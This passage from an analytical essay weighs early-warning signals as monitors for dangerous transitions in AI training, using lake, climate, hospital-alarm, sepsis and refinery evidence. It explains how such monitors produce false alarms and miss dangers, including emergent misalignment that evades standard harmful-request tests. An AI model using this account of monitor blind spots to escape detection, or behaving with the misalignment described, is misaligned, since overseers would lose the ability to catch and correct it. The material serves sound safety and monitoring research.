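| Rising autocorrelation | 19 | 72 | 61 | 21% | 24% |

Burthe and colleagues report the false alarms as 53% and 47% of all cases. Those cases include only alarms and misses, so the percentages aren't false-positive rates, which would also require a count of the quiet periods. The researchers also tested whether the timing of warnings and turning points was related in the 35 records that had turning points. They found a significant relationship in two, about as many as chance would produce at the usual 5% level.

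A turning point isn't necessarily a tipping point, so this may not have been a fair test of the theory. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023), O'Brien, Deb and colleagues therefore first classified the abrupt changes in nine lakes, and only some looked like the kind of transition that critical slowing down should precede. Most signals still did no better than chance. The best group of methods classified 59% of monthly and 71% of yearly records correctly, but the uncertainty ranges for both figures included 50%. These were also best-case results, because the researchers chose the data processing that worked best on lakes that did change.

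A machine-learning detector in the same study shows how misleading sensitivity can be on its own. On monthly data, it detected 92% of the records that led to a transition, but also gave false alarms on 80% of those that didn't. Its likelihood ratio was therefore 0.92/0.80, or 1.15. Of the 286 records in the study, 44 led to a transition, so about 17% of its alarms would have been right, compared with 15% for alarms that went off at random. A version trained on rescaled data detected only 12% of the records that led to a transition and gave false alarms on 23% of the others. Its likelihood ratio was about 0.5, so a record that set off an alarm was less likely than average to lead to a transition.

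The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* concludes that the success of these signals depends on the mechanism behind the change. The evidence is strongest in shallow lakes, where nutrients build up slowly, and weak and inconsistent in coral reefs. Marten Scheffer, an ecologist who helped to develop the theory, told Resource (2017) that a shift can never be predicted because it always involves chance. He said his field now preferred the term "indicators of resilience" to "early warning signals". The new term means only that a system has become easier to disturb.

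Part of this poor record comes from sparse data, which is a smaller problem in AI training. An ecologist may have one count per year, while a developer can take thousands of readings and measure the same checkpoint again. But warnings in AI training also depend on the mechanism behind the transition and on how the data is processed. Nobody knows which mechanism produces most transitions in a large model, and the settings of the LLC sampler can change its readings as much as rescaling changed the lake detector's.

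Ecologists face the same difficulty as a developer watching a live training run. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* points out that researchers usually assess warning signals after the fact, while a manager has to judge a population whose fate is unknown and has no agreed rule for how large a change should cause concern.

### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

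The most consequential use of critical slowing down concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north near the surface and cold water south at depth. A collapse would greatly change the climate of Europe and the tropics. Continuous measurements across the whole ocean began only in 2004, so researchers use sea surface temperatures as a stand-in when they want a longer record.

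In *Warning of a Forthcoming Collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2023), Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen found that variance and autocorrelation had both risen in North Atlantic temperatures recorded since 1870. They assumed that the circulation was drifting steadily towards a tipping point, fitted a model of that process and extrapolated. They estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% interval from 2025 to 2095. They acknowledged that other mechanisms were possible, but considered the signs too serious to ignore.

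Peter Ditlevsen had earlier been a prominent sceptic of such warnings. In *Tipping Points: Early Warning and Wishful Thinking* (2010), he and Sigfus Johnsen examined abrupt warmings during the last ice age and concluded that random fluctuations had probably caused them, which would make them very hard to predict. They did not find a rise in both variance and autocorrelation before those warmings. A rise in both is stronger evidence of an approaching tipping point than a rise in variance alone.

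Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) replied in *Uncertainties Too Large to Predict Tipping Times of Major Earth System Components from Historical Data*. They questioned the assumption of a steady drift, the use of temperatures from one region to represent the whole circulation, and the quality of the older data. When they varied these choices, the estimated date ranged from 2050 to 8065. One of them, Niklas Boers, had reported signs of declining stability in 2021, so the disagreement is mainly about whether researchers can estimate a date from such signs.

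Changes in data quality can cause false alarms. Suppose the true temperature has a variance of 1 and an autocorrelation of 0.5, and the measurement errors are independent. If the errors also have a variance of 1, the autocorrelation of the recorded temperatures is 0.5 × 1/(1 + 1) = 0.25. If better coverage later cuts the error variance to 0.1, the recorded autocorrelation rises to 0.5 × 1/1.1 = 0.45. The ocean would seem to be slowing down although only the measurements had changed. The same false alarm could occur in AI training if a developer started, halfway through a run, to use more computing power for each reading.

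Developers can avoid this problem by measuring all their saved checkpoints again in the same way, whereas climate scientists can't remeasure the temperatures of 1870 with better thermometers. But a company training its largest model has only one training run of that size to study, and extrapolating a date for a dangerous transition would require the same kind of assumption, that the model is drifting steadily towards it.

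### Signals in students who dropped out

*Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (Saqr, López-Pernas and colleagues, 2026) looked for critical slowing down in 1.67 million attempts at maths problems by 9,401 students who stopped using an online learning platform before finishing their practice. Each student's score on a problem was its difference from the average of all students, so typical scores were close to zero. The researchers tracked six indicators, including variance and autocorrelation, and found at least one warning for 88.2% of the students.

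That figure measures sensitivity. The data contained only students who dropped out, so there is no way to tell how often the same indicators would rise in students who kept going. The warnings came mostly in the second half of each record, which the researchers consider typical of critical slowing down. However, the method used a window of 50 problems, more than a quarter of the average record, which may explain why almost no warnings came in the first quarter.

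In 1,021 cases, all the warnings came in the first half, long before the student left. Saqr and colleagues concluded that most of these were not false alarms, because 77.8% of the students moved to a new level of performance afterwards. Scores rose in 58.9% of the cases and fell in 41.1%. The researchers stress that critical slowing down shows that the current state is becoming unstable, but not whether the next one will be better or worse. The same warning could therefore come before a student gives up or before they master harder material.

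The 77.8% is weaker evidence than it seems because it includes any change of at least 25% in the average score, which is very small when the average is close to zero. Suppose a student's true average stays at 0.1, individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the student does 89 problems before the warning and 89 after. The two averages would differ by at least 0.025, a quarter of 0.1, about 58% of the time by chance. Only 29.2% of the changes were statistically significant, and the study doesn't report how often students without a warning changed by as much.

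AI developers could make the missing comparison by choosing random checkpoints without an alarm and measuring how much the model changes after each. The alarm alone would still not show whether a change will be for better or worse, since a signal of instability can precede an improvement in a neural network too, as it did in the image model trained with smaller batches. But a developer can copy the model at the moment of the alarm, train the copy further and test what it becomes, whereas a teacher has to wait to see how a student changes.

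## What happens when people receive too many alarms?

When most alarms are false, people tend to answer fewer of them, answer them later, or switch them off. A monitor can therefore detect a danger and still fail because nobody acts on its alarm. Investigators have linked hospital deaths to this problem, and an excess of alarms contributed to a refinery explosion in Wales. But people don't always respond worse when false alarms are common. In one study of air traffic control, nearly half of the alerts were false, and controllers who received more false alerts were no slower to respond to real ones.

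### Alarms in intensive care

In intensive care, a monitor raises an alarm when a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing or blood oxygen crosses a limit. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five intensive care units of a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most only displayed a message, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

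Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm, using all the recordings available from each patient. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false. Drew and colleagues call this the false-positive rate, but it is the share of alarms that were false, so precision was about 11%. About 32% of alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping, were false, compared with 97% for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow rhythm.

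One patient set off 45% of the alarms in this sample. The patient's heartbeat was faint in six of the seven electrical recordings, so the monitor kept missing beats. But this patient doesn't explain the poor overall result. Even if all of this patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

Some false alarms came from noise. Brushing one's teeth, for example, can shake the electrodes and produce a trace that looks like a deadly rhythm. Other alarms were correct, but what they detected was harmless, as with an alarm set off by a benign transition in AI training. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. The nurse scientists confirmed 502 of them as real, but 334 of those came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode automatically. Of the remaining 168 episodes, only 12 lasted at least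 30 seconds, the point at which doctors following guidelines would consider drug treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died. Staff received about 320 alarms for this rhythm for each of these 12 emergencies.

### Patient deaths

In 2010, a patient at a US medical centre died after several alarms had sounded for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that *alarm fatigue*, in which staff become desensitised by frequent alarms, had contributed to the death.

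Three years later, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued a national warning about medical device alarms. Its *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013) cites more than 560 alarm-related deaths in a government database over four years. Becker's ASC Review's *Joint Commission issues alert on medical device alarm safety* reports 566 deaths, but over five and a half years, from January 2005 to June 2010. The yearly average is about 140 deaths by the first account and 103 by the second.

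The Joint Commission's database contained 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, according to the patient safety organisation ECRI. Eighty patients died, 13 permanently lost some bodily function, and five needed extra care or a longer stay. Hospitals are known to underreport these events.

Alarm fatigue didn't necessarily cause all of these deaths. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert 50* also warns of devices that sound alike and unchanged default settings. The records leave out cases in which an alarm saved a patient, so they can't show how often staff fail to respond.

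### An alarm that predicts sepsis

Bedside monitors mostly show a patient's current condition. Alarms for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are closer to what AI researchers want because they use a computed score to predict a danger before it is obvious. Epic, which makes medical records software, sells a model that updates each patient's score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first version.

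*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At a threshold score of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays. It detected 843 cases of sepsis and missed 1,709, which gives a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%. An alert therefore raised the probability of sepsis only from 7% to 12%. Of the patients the model correctly identified, 183 had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

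The workload looks heavier if staff respond to every high score. Doctors who re-examined patients each time the score exceeded 6 would evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic replied that the Michigan researchers had set the threshold too low, and pointed to a smaller South Carolina study in which the system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside tests in which the system's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

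Epic released a new version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For the next table, they set each system's threshold so that the model detected 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Precision | Alerts per case, 12 hours ahead |
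|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | 21 |

At the same sensitivity, the old version's precision was 7% to 14%. The new version is clearly better, but most of its alerts are still false. It ranked patients best at MetroHealth, but its precision was lower there than in Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common. The score needed to detect 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37, so a threshold copied from one hospital could work badly in another.

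Wong, Currey and colleagues also simulated a rule that silences further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. The rule greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate.

### The Milford Haven explosion

Too many alarms can be a problem even when each one is accurate. On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up in the plant for hours. Flammable hydrocarbons then escaped and exploded. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that the two operators had received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds.

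Nobody can investigate an alarm in that time, and a crucial one is easy to miss among hundreds of others. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* states that too many alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also lists poor maintenance, displays that gave no overview of the plant, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, so fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the accident.

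Engineers now have numerical limits for such *alarm floods*. Under EEMUA 191, an industry guide from an association of equipment users, an average of one alarm per operator every ten minutes is acceptable in normal operation. In the first ten minutes after a major disturbance, up to ten alarms are manageable and more than 100 are excessive. ISA-18.2, an American standard, has similar limits. At Milford Haven, the rate was about 125 alarms per operator in ten minutes. A nurse with two patients in the San Francisco units would have heard 2.6 alarms every ten minutes on an ordinary day, well above the limit for a refinery in normal operation.

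### Why people stop responding

One explanation is that people respond more often to alarms that are more often right. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding manual task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students showed *probability matching*, meaning they answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. The other 10% or so followed an all-or-none strategy.

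Probability matching works badly if people can't tell which alarms are true. Someone who answers a random quarter of the alarms answers only a quarter of the true ones. If a monitor has sensitivity s and precision p, it detects a danger and gets a response with probability

s × p.

For the training monitor in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 99% and a precision of 1%, this is about 1%. Bliss and colleagues didn't test alarms that were so rarely right, so people might behave differently with them. People would do better to answer every alarm if a miss would be very harmful, or none if answering isn't worthwhile.

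Probability matching can also change which threshold is best. In the earlier bell-curve example, a threshold of 2.15 was best, but only if someone investigated every alarm. With probability matching, the team would detect and investigate the dangerous transition about 0.12% of the time at that threshold, and 0.18% of the time at a threshold of 3, where alarms are rarer but more often true. Both figures are so low that changing how the team responds to alarms would help far more than changing the threshold.

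People also respond more slowly when many warnings are false. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) paid participants bonuses for accurate tracking and quick responses to warnings, and penalized poor performance. Participants responded quickly when most warnings were true and mostly slowly when few were. When the share of true warnings was in between, response times fell into a fast group and a slow group. These strategies were close to optimal for the payments in the experiment.

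People who respond slowly to alarms may therefore be dividing their attention sensibly rather than being careless. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*, found something similar when student pilots watched for nearby aircraft while doing a task that resembled flying. As false alerts became more common, the students followed alerts less often and did better at the flying task. Asking people to be more vigilant is unlikely to help much if their other work still depends on ignoring alarms.

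Switching an alarm off has a more lasting effect because it also removes later true alarms. Drew and colleagues warn that hospital staff may silence alarms from a central station without checking the patient, or disable them permanently.

### When false alarms do little harm

The *cry-wolf effect* is the idea that false alarms make people ignore true ones. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for this effect among real air traffic controllers. The study used radar records from five US facilities to examine 497 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close together. Of these alerts, 47% were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more ignored alerts, slower responses to true ones, or more cases of aircraft coming too close.

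False alerts may have had little effect on the controllers because they could see the aircraft on radar and judge the danger for themselves. They often acted before the alert went off, which suggests that it was a backup. The alerts were also right about half of the time, far more often than the intensive care alarms. The comparison covered only five facilities, so it could have missed a moderate cry-wolf effect.

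The share of false alerts also depends on the definition. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft en route and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances, based partly on how often and when controllers responded. If a controller had already solved the problem, a correct alert might count as a nuisance by this method but as a true alert in the radar records.

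Hospital evidence is mixed too. Bonafide and colleagues filmed 551 hours of care by 38 nurses at a children's hospital. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms required action, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*. The typical response took 10.4 minutes. But Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that nurses responded to alarms for deadly heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes. The number of needless alarms in the previous two hours did not affect how quickly they responded.

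Nurses did respond faster when earlier alarms had required intervention, in 5.5 minutes instead of 10.7. They seem to have used what they knew about the patient and the type of alarm to decide which alarms could wait. That is much better than ignoring alarms at random, but it could fail when a seemingly stable patient suddenly gets worse. The study also doesn't rule out that months or years of needless alarms had already slowed every response. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that researchers have no agreed measure of alarm fatigue and lack evidence of how closely it is related to the number of alarms.

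### Reducing the number of alarms

The simplest remedy is to remove alarms that require no action. One San Francisco patient with a lasting irregular heartbeat had a typical heart rate of 130 to 135 beats per minute, and the hospital's default limit for the high heart rate alarm was 130. The monitor raised 15,433 alarms for a high heart rate and another 15,296 for the irregular rhythm, which staff already knew about. Together they averaged 211 alarms per hour over the six-day stay. Drew and colleagues point out that a nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and changed the rhythm alarm to a silent message.

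Boston Medical Center made such changes for a whole heart ward. Whalen and colleagues reported in 2014 that the hospital widened the heart-rate limits and replaced low-level warnings, which stopped by themselves, with alarms that a nurse had to answer in person. The number of audible alarms fell 89%, from 87,823 to 9,967 a week, and the hospital found no harm to patients from missed alarms. Because the hospital changed the limits, the urgency levels and the required response together, the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

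Delaying alarms can eliminate those that would soon stop on their own. In the San Francisco heart unit, monitors raised 6,196 alarms for changes in part of the heartbeat that can indicate a poor blood supply. The medical criterion requires the change to last at least a minute, but only 9% of the alarms met it. A one-minute delay would have eliminated the other 91%, but staff would have learned about each real problem a minute later. The same delay would be unacceptable for an alarm that signals a stopped heart.

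Grading alarms by urgency helps people decide what to answer first, if few alarms have the highest grade. The 1.2-minute response to deadly rhythms suggests that nurses use such grades, although the study did not compare responses before and after a change in grading. ISA-18.2 suggests giving about 5% of alarms high priority, 15% medium and 80% low.

Someone must also be responsible for each alarm. In the children's hospital, nurses who cared for one patient responded in 3.5 minutes, compared with 10.6 minutes for those who cared for more than two. A nurse with one patient knows who should respond, but also has less other work, so we can't attribute the difference to clear responsibility alone.

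Instructions seem to have a smaller effect. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management by nurses in Intensive Care Units* counted a response as effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the patient's signs, and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. The share of effective responses rose from 38.9% before nurses received the manual to 46.9% afterwards. More than half of the alarms still went unanswered or received a late or inadequate response.

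### Alarms for a team that trains AI

A training team would probably receive far fewer alarms than a nurse does. The monitor in the earlier example raises about 101 alarms per run, or roughly one a day if the run lasts 100 days. The refinery guide would accept 144 a day. But a nurse can often check an alarm in a minute, whereas an engineer might need hours to find out what changed in a network. The limit on a training team's alarms should therefore depend on the total time needed to check them.

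Suppose one engineer works eight hours a day, alarms arrive at random, and an investigation takes six hours on average but varies a lot. Let ρ be the share of the engineer's time that investigations take up. In the standard queueing model, which assumes exponentially distributed investigation times, the average wait before work on an alarm begins is

ρ / (1 − ρ) × 6 hours.

With one alarm per working day, ρ is 0.75 and the average wait is 18 working hours. With 1.2 alarms per day, ρ is 0.9 and the average wait rises to 54 working hours, or almost seven working days. Above 1.33 alarms per day, the backlog grows without limit. A modest increase in false alarms could delay the response to a true one by days while the model continues to train.

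Bursts of alarms would make this worse. If many features form together and set off 20 alarms within an hour, the engineer has a small alarm flood. Grouping the alarms would help, and so would silencing repeats for a while. Silencing is riskier here than for sepsis, though, because a second alarm in a training run may come from a different transition, while a repeat sepsis alert for the same patient usually concerns the same illness.

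The cost of stopping a run also affects how people respond to alarms. A hypothetical run on 10,000 processors that cost $2 an hour each would waste $480,000 for every day it stood idle. Pausing for a day at each of 100 false alarms would cost $48 million. Getty and colleagues' participants adapted to bonuses and penalties, and engineers would probably do the same. If their managers blame them for delays but rarely find out about missed dangers, they have good reason to dismiss alarms. They could then try to keep a run going when they should stop it, much as the refinery operators tried to keep their unit running.

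Companies could reduce this pressure by making the first response less disruptive. For example, an alarm could trigger a checkpoint save and a set of tests while training continues, and the team would pause the run only if a test found a problem. Companies should also name one person who must answer each alarm and has the authority to pause the run, ideally someone whose performance review doesn't depend on finishing it on time.

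Training teams also have less information for judging an alarm than nurses or controllers do. A controller can look at the radar, and an experienced nurse knows what a real emergency looks like. An engineer who sees the LLC jump can't tell from the number what has formed, and may never have seen a dangerous transition. If 1% of alarms are true and alarms are independent, there is about a 37% chance that the first 100 will all be false. After 100 false alarms, the team may no longer expect to find anything.

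Drills could provide some of the missing experience. A company could occasionally give the team an alarm from a small model deliberately trained to misbehave, without telling them it was a test. It could then record how long they took to respond and whether they found the problem. Regular drills would show whether responses were becoming slower or less thorough. But if drills became much more common than real dangers, engineers might assume that every true alarm was a drill.

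## Can follow-up checks separate harmless transitions from dangerous ones?

A warning signal can be useful even if it can't tell dangerous changes from harmless ones. Hoogland and colleagues wanted such a signal to show "when and where to look", and researchers could then use a second test to determine which transitions matter. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the second test makes the same mistakes as the signal.

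In the earlier example, the monitor raises an average of 0.99 true alarms and about 100 false ones per run. Suppose a follow-up test flags 90% of dangerous transitions and 5% of harmless ones. The test leaves 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.89 true alarms and 100 × 0.05 = 5 false ones, so precision rises from 1% to 0.89 / 5.89, or about 15%. Developers would have to study about six cases in depth, with an 89% chance that the dangerous transition is among them.

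### When both tests make the same mistakes

The 5% may be too optimistic. If developers measured it on randomly chosen harmless transitions, it may not apply to the unusual ones that set off the monitor. Suppose 26 of the 100 false alarms come from harmless transitions with an oddity that always triggers both tests, and the other 74 each have a 5% chance of triggering the follow-up too. About 30 false alarms then remain, and precision is only 3%.

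| Check after the alarm | True alarms left | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 100 | 1% |
| Follow-up with independent errors | 0.89 | 5 | 15% |
| Follow-up with shared errors | 0.89 | 30 | 3% |
| Two follow-ups, all errors independent | 0.80 | 0.25 | 76% |

A follow-up check that shares some of the monitor's errors can still have an overall false-positive rate of 5%. It would flag about 500 of the 9,999 harmless transitions, including 30 of the 100 that set off the monitor. Developers should therefore measure the check's error rate on harmless transitions that have already caused an alarm. Making the check more accurate on ordinary transitions would hardly help, because even if it cleared the other 74, precision would rise only to 3.3%.

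Comparison models trained on harmless data can show which tests raise false alarms together. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* describes two behavioural measures that shifted sharply in models fine-tuned on insecure code. Fine-tuning on secure code, the harmless comparison, left the first measure near its original value but partly shifted the second. Requiring both measures to shift would avoid some of the false alarms that the second would cause alone.

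### Ranking changes by size

The simplest way to sort alarms is to investigate large changes and ignore small ones. This removes many alarms caused by noise or minor skills. But ranking alarms by the signal that triggered them only amounts to raising that signal's threshold. If dangerous transitions are no larger than harmless ones, keeping the largest tenth of the alarms keeps only a tenth of the true ones, and precision stays at 1%. Murfet expected transitions to range widely in scale, but that doesn't mean the dangerous ones are the largest.

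The size of a transition also depends on how researchers measure it. The formation of induction heads is a large transition when measured by its effect on the loss. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed how the attention heads of a model with three million weights respond to different kinds of text. The largest pattern, which seemed to reflect where words begin and end, accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The pattern that separated the induction circuit from the other heads accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%. Keeping only the largest pattern would have discarded the induction circuit, even though it is the model's best-known circuit.

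A dangerous change can also involve very few weights. *An Emergent Mirage* describes a model with 14 billion weights that became broadly misaligned through a single rank-1 adapter, which changes a weight matrix only by the product of two vectors. A large scaling factor amplified the adapter's effect, so the change was narrow but not necessarily weak. A filter based on the number of weights involved would probably have discarded this change, while one based on how much the model's output changed might have kept it.

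### Finding which part of the network changed

A single LLC for the whole network doesn't show where a change occurred. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) introduced *refined LLCs*, which can measure individual parts of the network. For one attention head, the random walk changes only that head's weights. In the earlier example with loss a² + b⁴, the whole network has an LLC of ¾, but a component that contains only b has an LLC of ¼. Researchers can also compute the loss on one kind of data, such as computer code, to measure how much of a head's complexity concerns that data.

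They applied this to the two-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. Heads with the same function had similarly shaped LLC curves, and a clustering algorithm sorted the heads into the right types from the curves alone. The two induction heads had nearly the same LLC on ordinary text, but one had a much higher LLC on code. The researchers disabled each head in turn and confirmed that this one was more important for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

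Refined LLCs also showed a change that the whole-model LLC had not. Several first-layer heads memorised common phrases, then seemed to lose information about the simplest ones. At step 8,500, one of these heads helped predict one set of phrases. By the end of training, disabling it mainly harmed bracket matching, and further tests suggested that such heads now passed information to a bracket-matching head in the next layer. Their LLCs for simple phrases were still falling in stage LM5, where Hoogland and colleagues had found no significant change. An alarm in LM5 might therefore have come from a benign transition rather than noise.

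Developers who know what a component does can dismiss alarms caused by harmless changes in it. But the bracket-matching example shows why they shouldn't exempt a component permanently. A head that starts out storing phrases can take on another job, and developers would miss the change if they had already listed the head as harmless.

Timing is another difficulty. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues report that they could not have confidently grouped the heads without seeing how their LLCs developed over training. When an alarm goes off in a live run, the part of the curve needed to identify the head may not exist yet.

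The method is harder to apply to larger models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested related measures on 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model with a billion weights. By disabling parts of the network, they identified 26 of its 144 components as a circuit for choosing the correct closing bracket. They then compared the components' importance for this task with their curvature, which is how sharply the model's predictions change when a component's weights move slightly.

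From one checkpoint to the next, changes in a component's curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its importance, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But they correlated almost as strongly, at 0.50, with the typical change in importance across the whole model, so curvature was better at showing when the model changed than which component had changed. Another measure, based on slightly scaling a component's output, had a correlation of 0.97 with the component's own importance. However, this measure is close to a mild version of disabling the component, and researchers can compute it only with inputs that exercise the relevant skill.

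LLC estimates at the final checkpoint ranked the components moderately well on artificial bracket strings, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where the team had not identified the circuit. Ji and colleagues also warn that with standard settings, SGLD moves each weight by several times its typical size, which changes the model's predictions, so the estimate describes the surroundings of a network that no longer behaves like the original.

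Checking components one at a time could also miss a danger that several of them share. In the Pythia model, disabling all eight first-layer heads together did far more damage than the total from disabling each one separately. The sum of the heads' curvatures tracked that total, but not the damage from disabling them together.

### Measuring the response to dangerous material

After locating a change, developers would want to know whether it affects anything dangerous. *Susceptibilities*, which Baker and colleagues introduced, measure how strongly a component responds to particular text. For component C and a token y that follows a context x, the susceptibility is

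χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where L is the average loss on ordinary text, φ is how much L rises when only C's weights vary, ℓ is the loss on y, and Cov is the covariance over many samples of nearby weights. It approximates how C would respond if the training data contained slightly more examples of y after x.

Suppose three samples give values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 for φ, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for ℓ − L. The covariance is 0.0013, so χ is −0.0013. The changes to C that do the most harm overall also do the most harm to this prediction. If χ is also lower than for most other tokens, C probably supports the prediction. A relatively high χ suggests that C works against the prediction.

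Developers could check an alarm by collecting text about dangerous behavior, such as deceiving users or attacking computers, and computing susceptibilities just before and after the transition. If the response to this text had barely changed, the alarm would be less worrying. This check would remove many of the false alarms caused by ordinary skills. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) found 510 interpretable clusters of tokens with similar susceptibilities in a Pythia model with 14 million weights, including one for commas in lists of email addresses. About half matched features that another method had found, and the clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

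Both studies used ordinary text. They show that susceptibilities can distinguish many harmless patterns, but they don't show whether susceptibilities can pick out a dangerous one. Some false alarms would probably remain. Induction heads, for example, help predict any repeated text, including repeated lines of malicious code. When these heads form, the response to dangerous material could change sharply even though the circuit has many harmless uses.

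### The probe-set problem

A signal computed on a probe set, such as Hennick and Corlouer's spectral heat capacity, can't detect a change that affects none of the inputs in that set. Suppose a new circuit affects only one in 10,000 inputs of the kind found in the training data. A random probe set of 100 such inputs has a 99% chance of containing none that the circuit affects. Developers would need about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one, and averaging over the set could easily hide the effect on a single input.

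If developers know what to look for, they can choose better inputs. If one input in ten in a collection exercises the circuit, 29 randomly chosen inputs have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. But a collection of texts about hacking might contain no input that reveals a tendency to manipulate users. A narrow probe set therefore works only if someone has anticipated the danger, which the LLC does not require.

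The choice of follow-up test can determine whether a team detects emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that narrow fine-tuning can cause. *An Emergent Mirage* tested its models on eight benign questions and found harmful answers, but it saw no strong sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests. It concluded that emergent misalignment mostly produces harmful answers to benign questions and leaves responses to harmful requests largely unchanged. A team that used only the harmful requests, which might seem the obvious choice, could have judged a misaligned model safe.

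*Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that misalignment appeared more readily when the test prompts had a similar underlying structure to the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, developers know which data they used and can design tests to match, but pretraining on a large part of the internet gives them no similar guide to which tests to run.

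Unrelated text is sometimes enough to reveal what a model was fine-tuned on. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using the first five tokens of random text. The average difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. An AI agent given these differences identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

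However, mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces. The researchers suspect the traces come from overfitting to very uniform data. Narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore be unrealistically easy test cases, and a check that works on them could fail on a danger that forms during ordinary training.

A mixed probe set would reduce the risk but not eliminate it. Developers could combine random text, material about known dangers, and innocent questions open-ended enough for a model to answer badly. They would have to report results for each part separately, because an average could hide a strong response in a small part.

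### Matching against earlier runs

Developers could also keep a list of transitions that recur in harmless runs and give low priority to alarms that match a listed transition in timing and location. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) supports this idea for a small language model. In four runs with different random seeds, the same kinds of tokens appeared in roughly the same places on a map based on susceptibilities.

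Suppose 80 of the 100 false alarms match transitions from earlier harmless runs, and the dangerous transition does not. Discarding the matches raises precision from 1% to 4.7%. If the follow-up check keeps its 90% sensitivity and 5% false-positive rate on the remaining alarms, precision reaches 47%.

Matching alarms to transitions seen in earlier runs works best for transitions that occur in nearly every run. If a harmless transition occurs in only 5% of runs, there is a 77% chance that none of five earlier runs contains it. The alarms left after matching would therefore include many rare but harmless events. A larger model might also go through familiar transitions at different times or in different components, so developers would have to decide how close a match must be.

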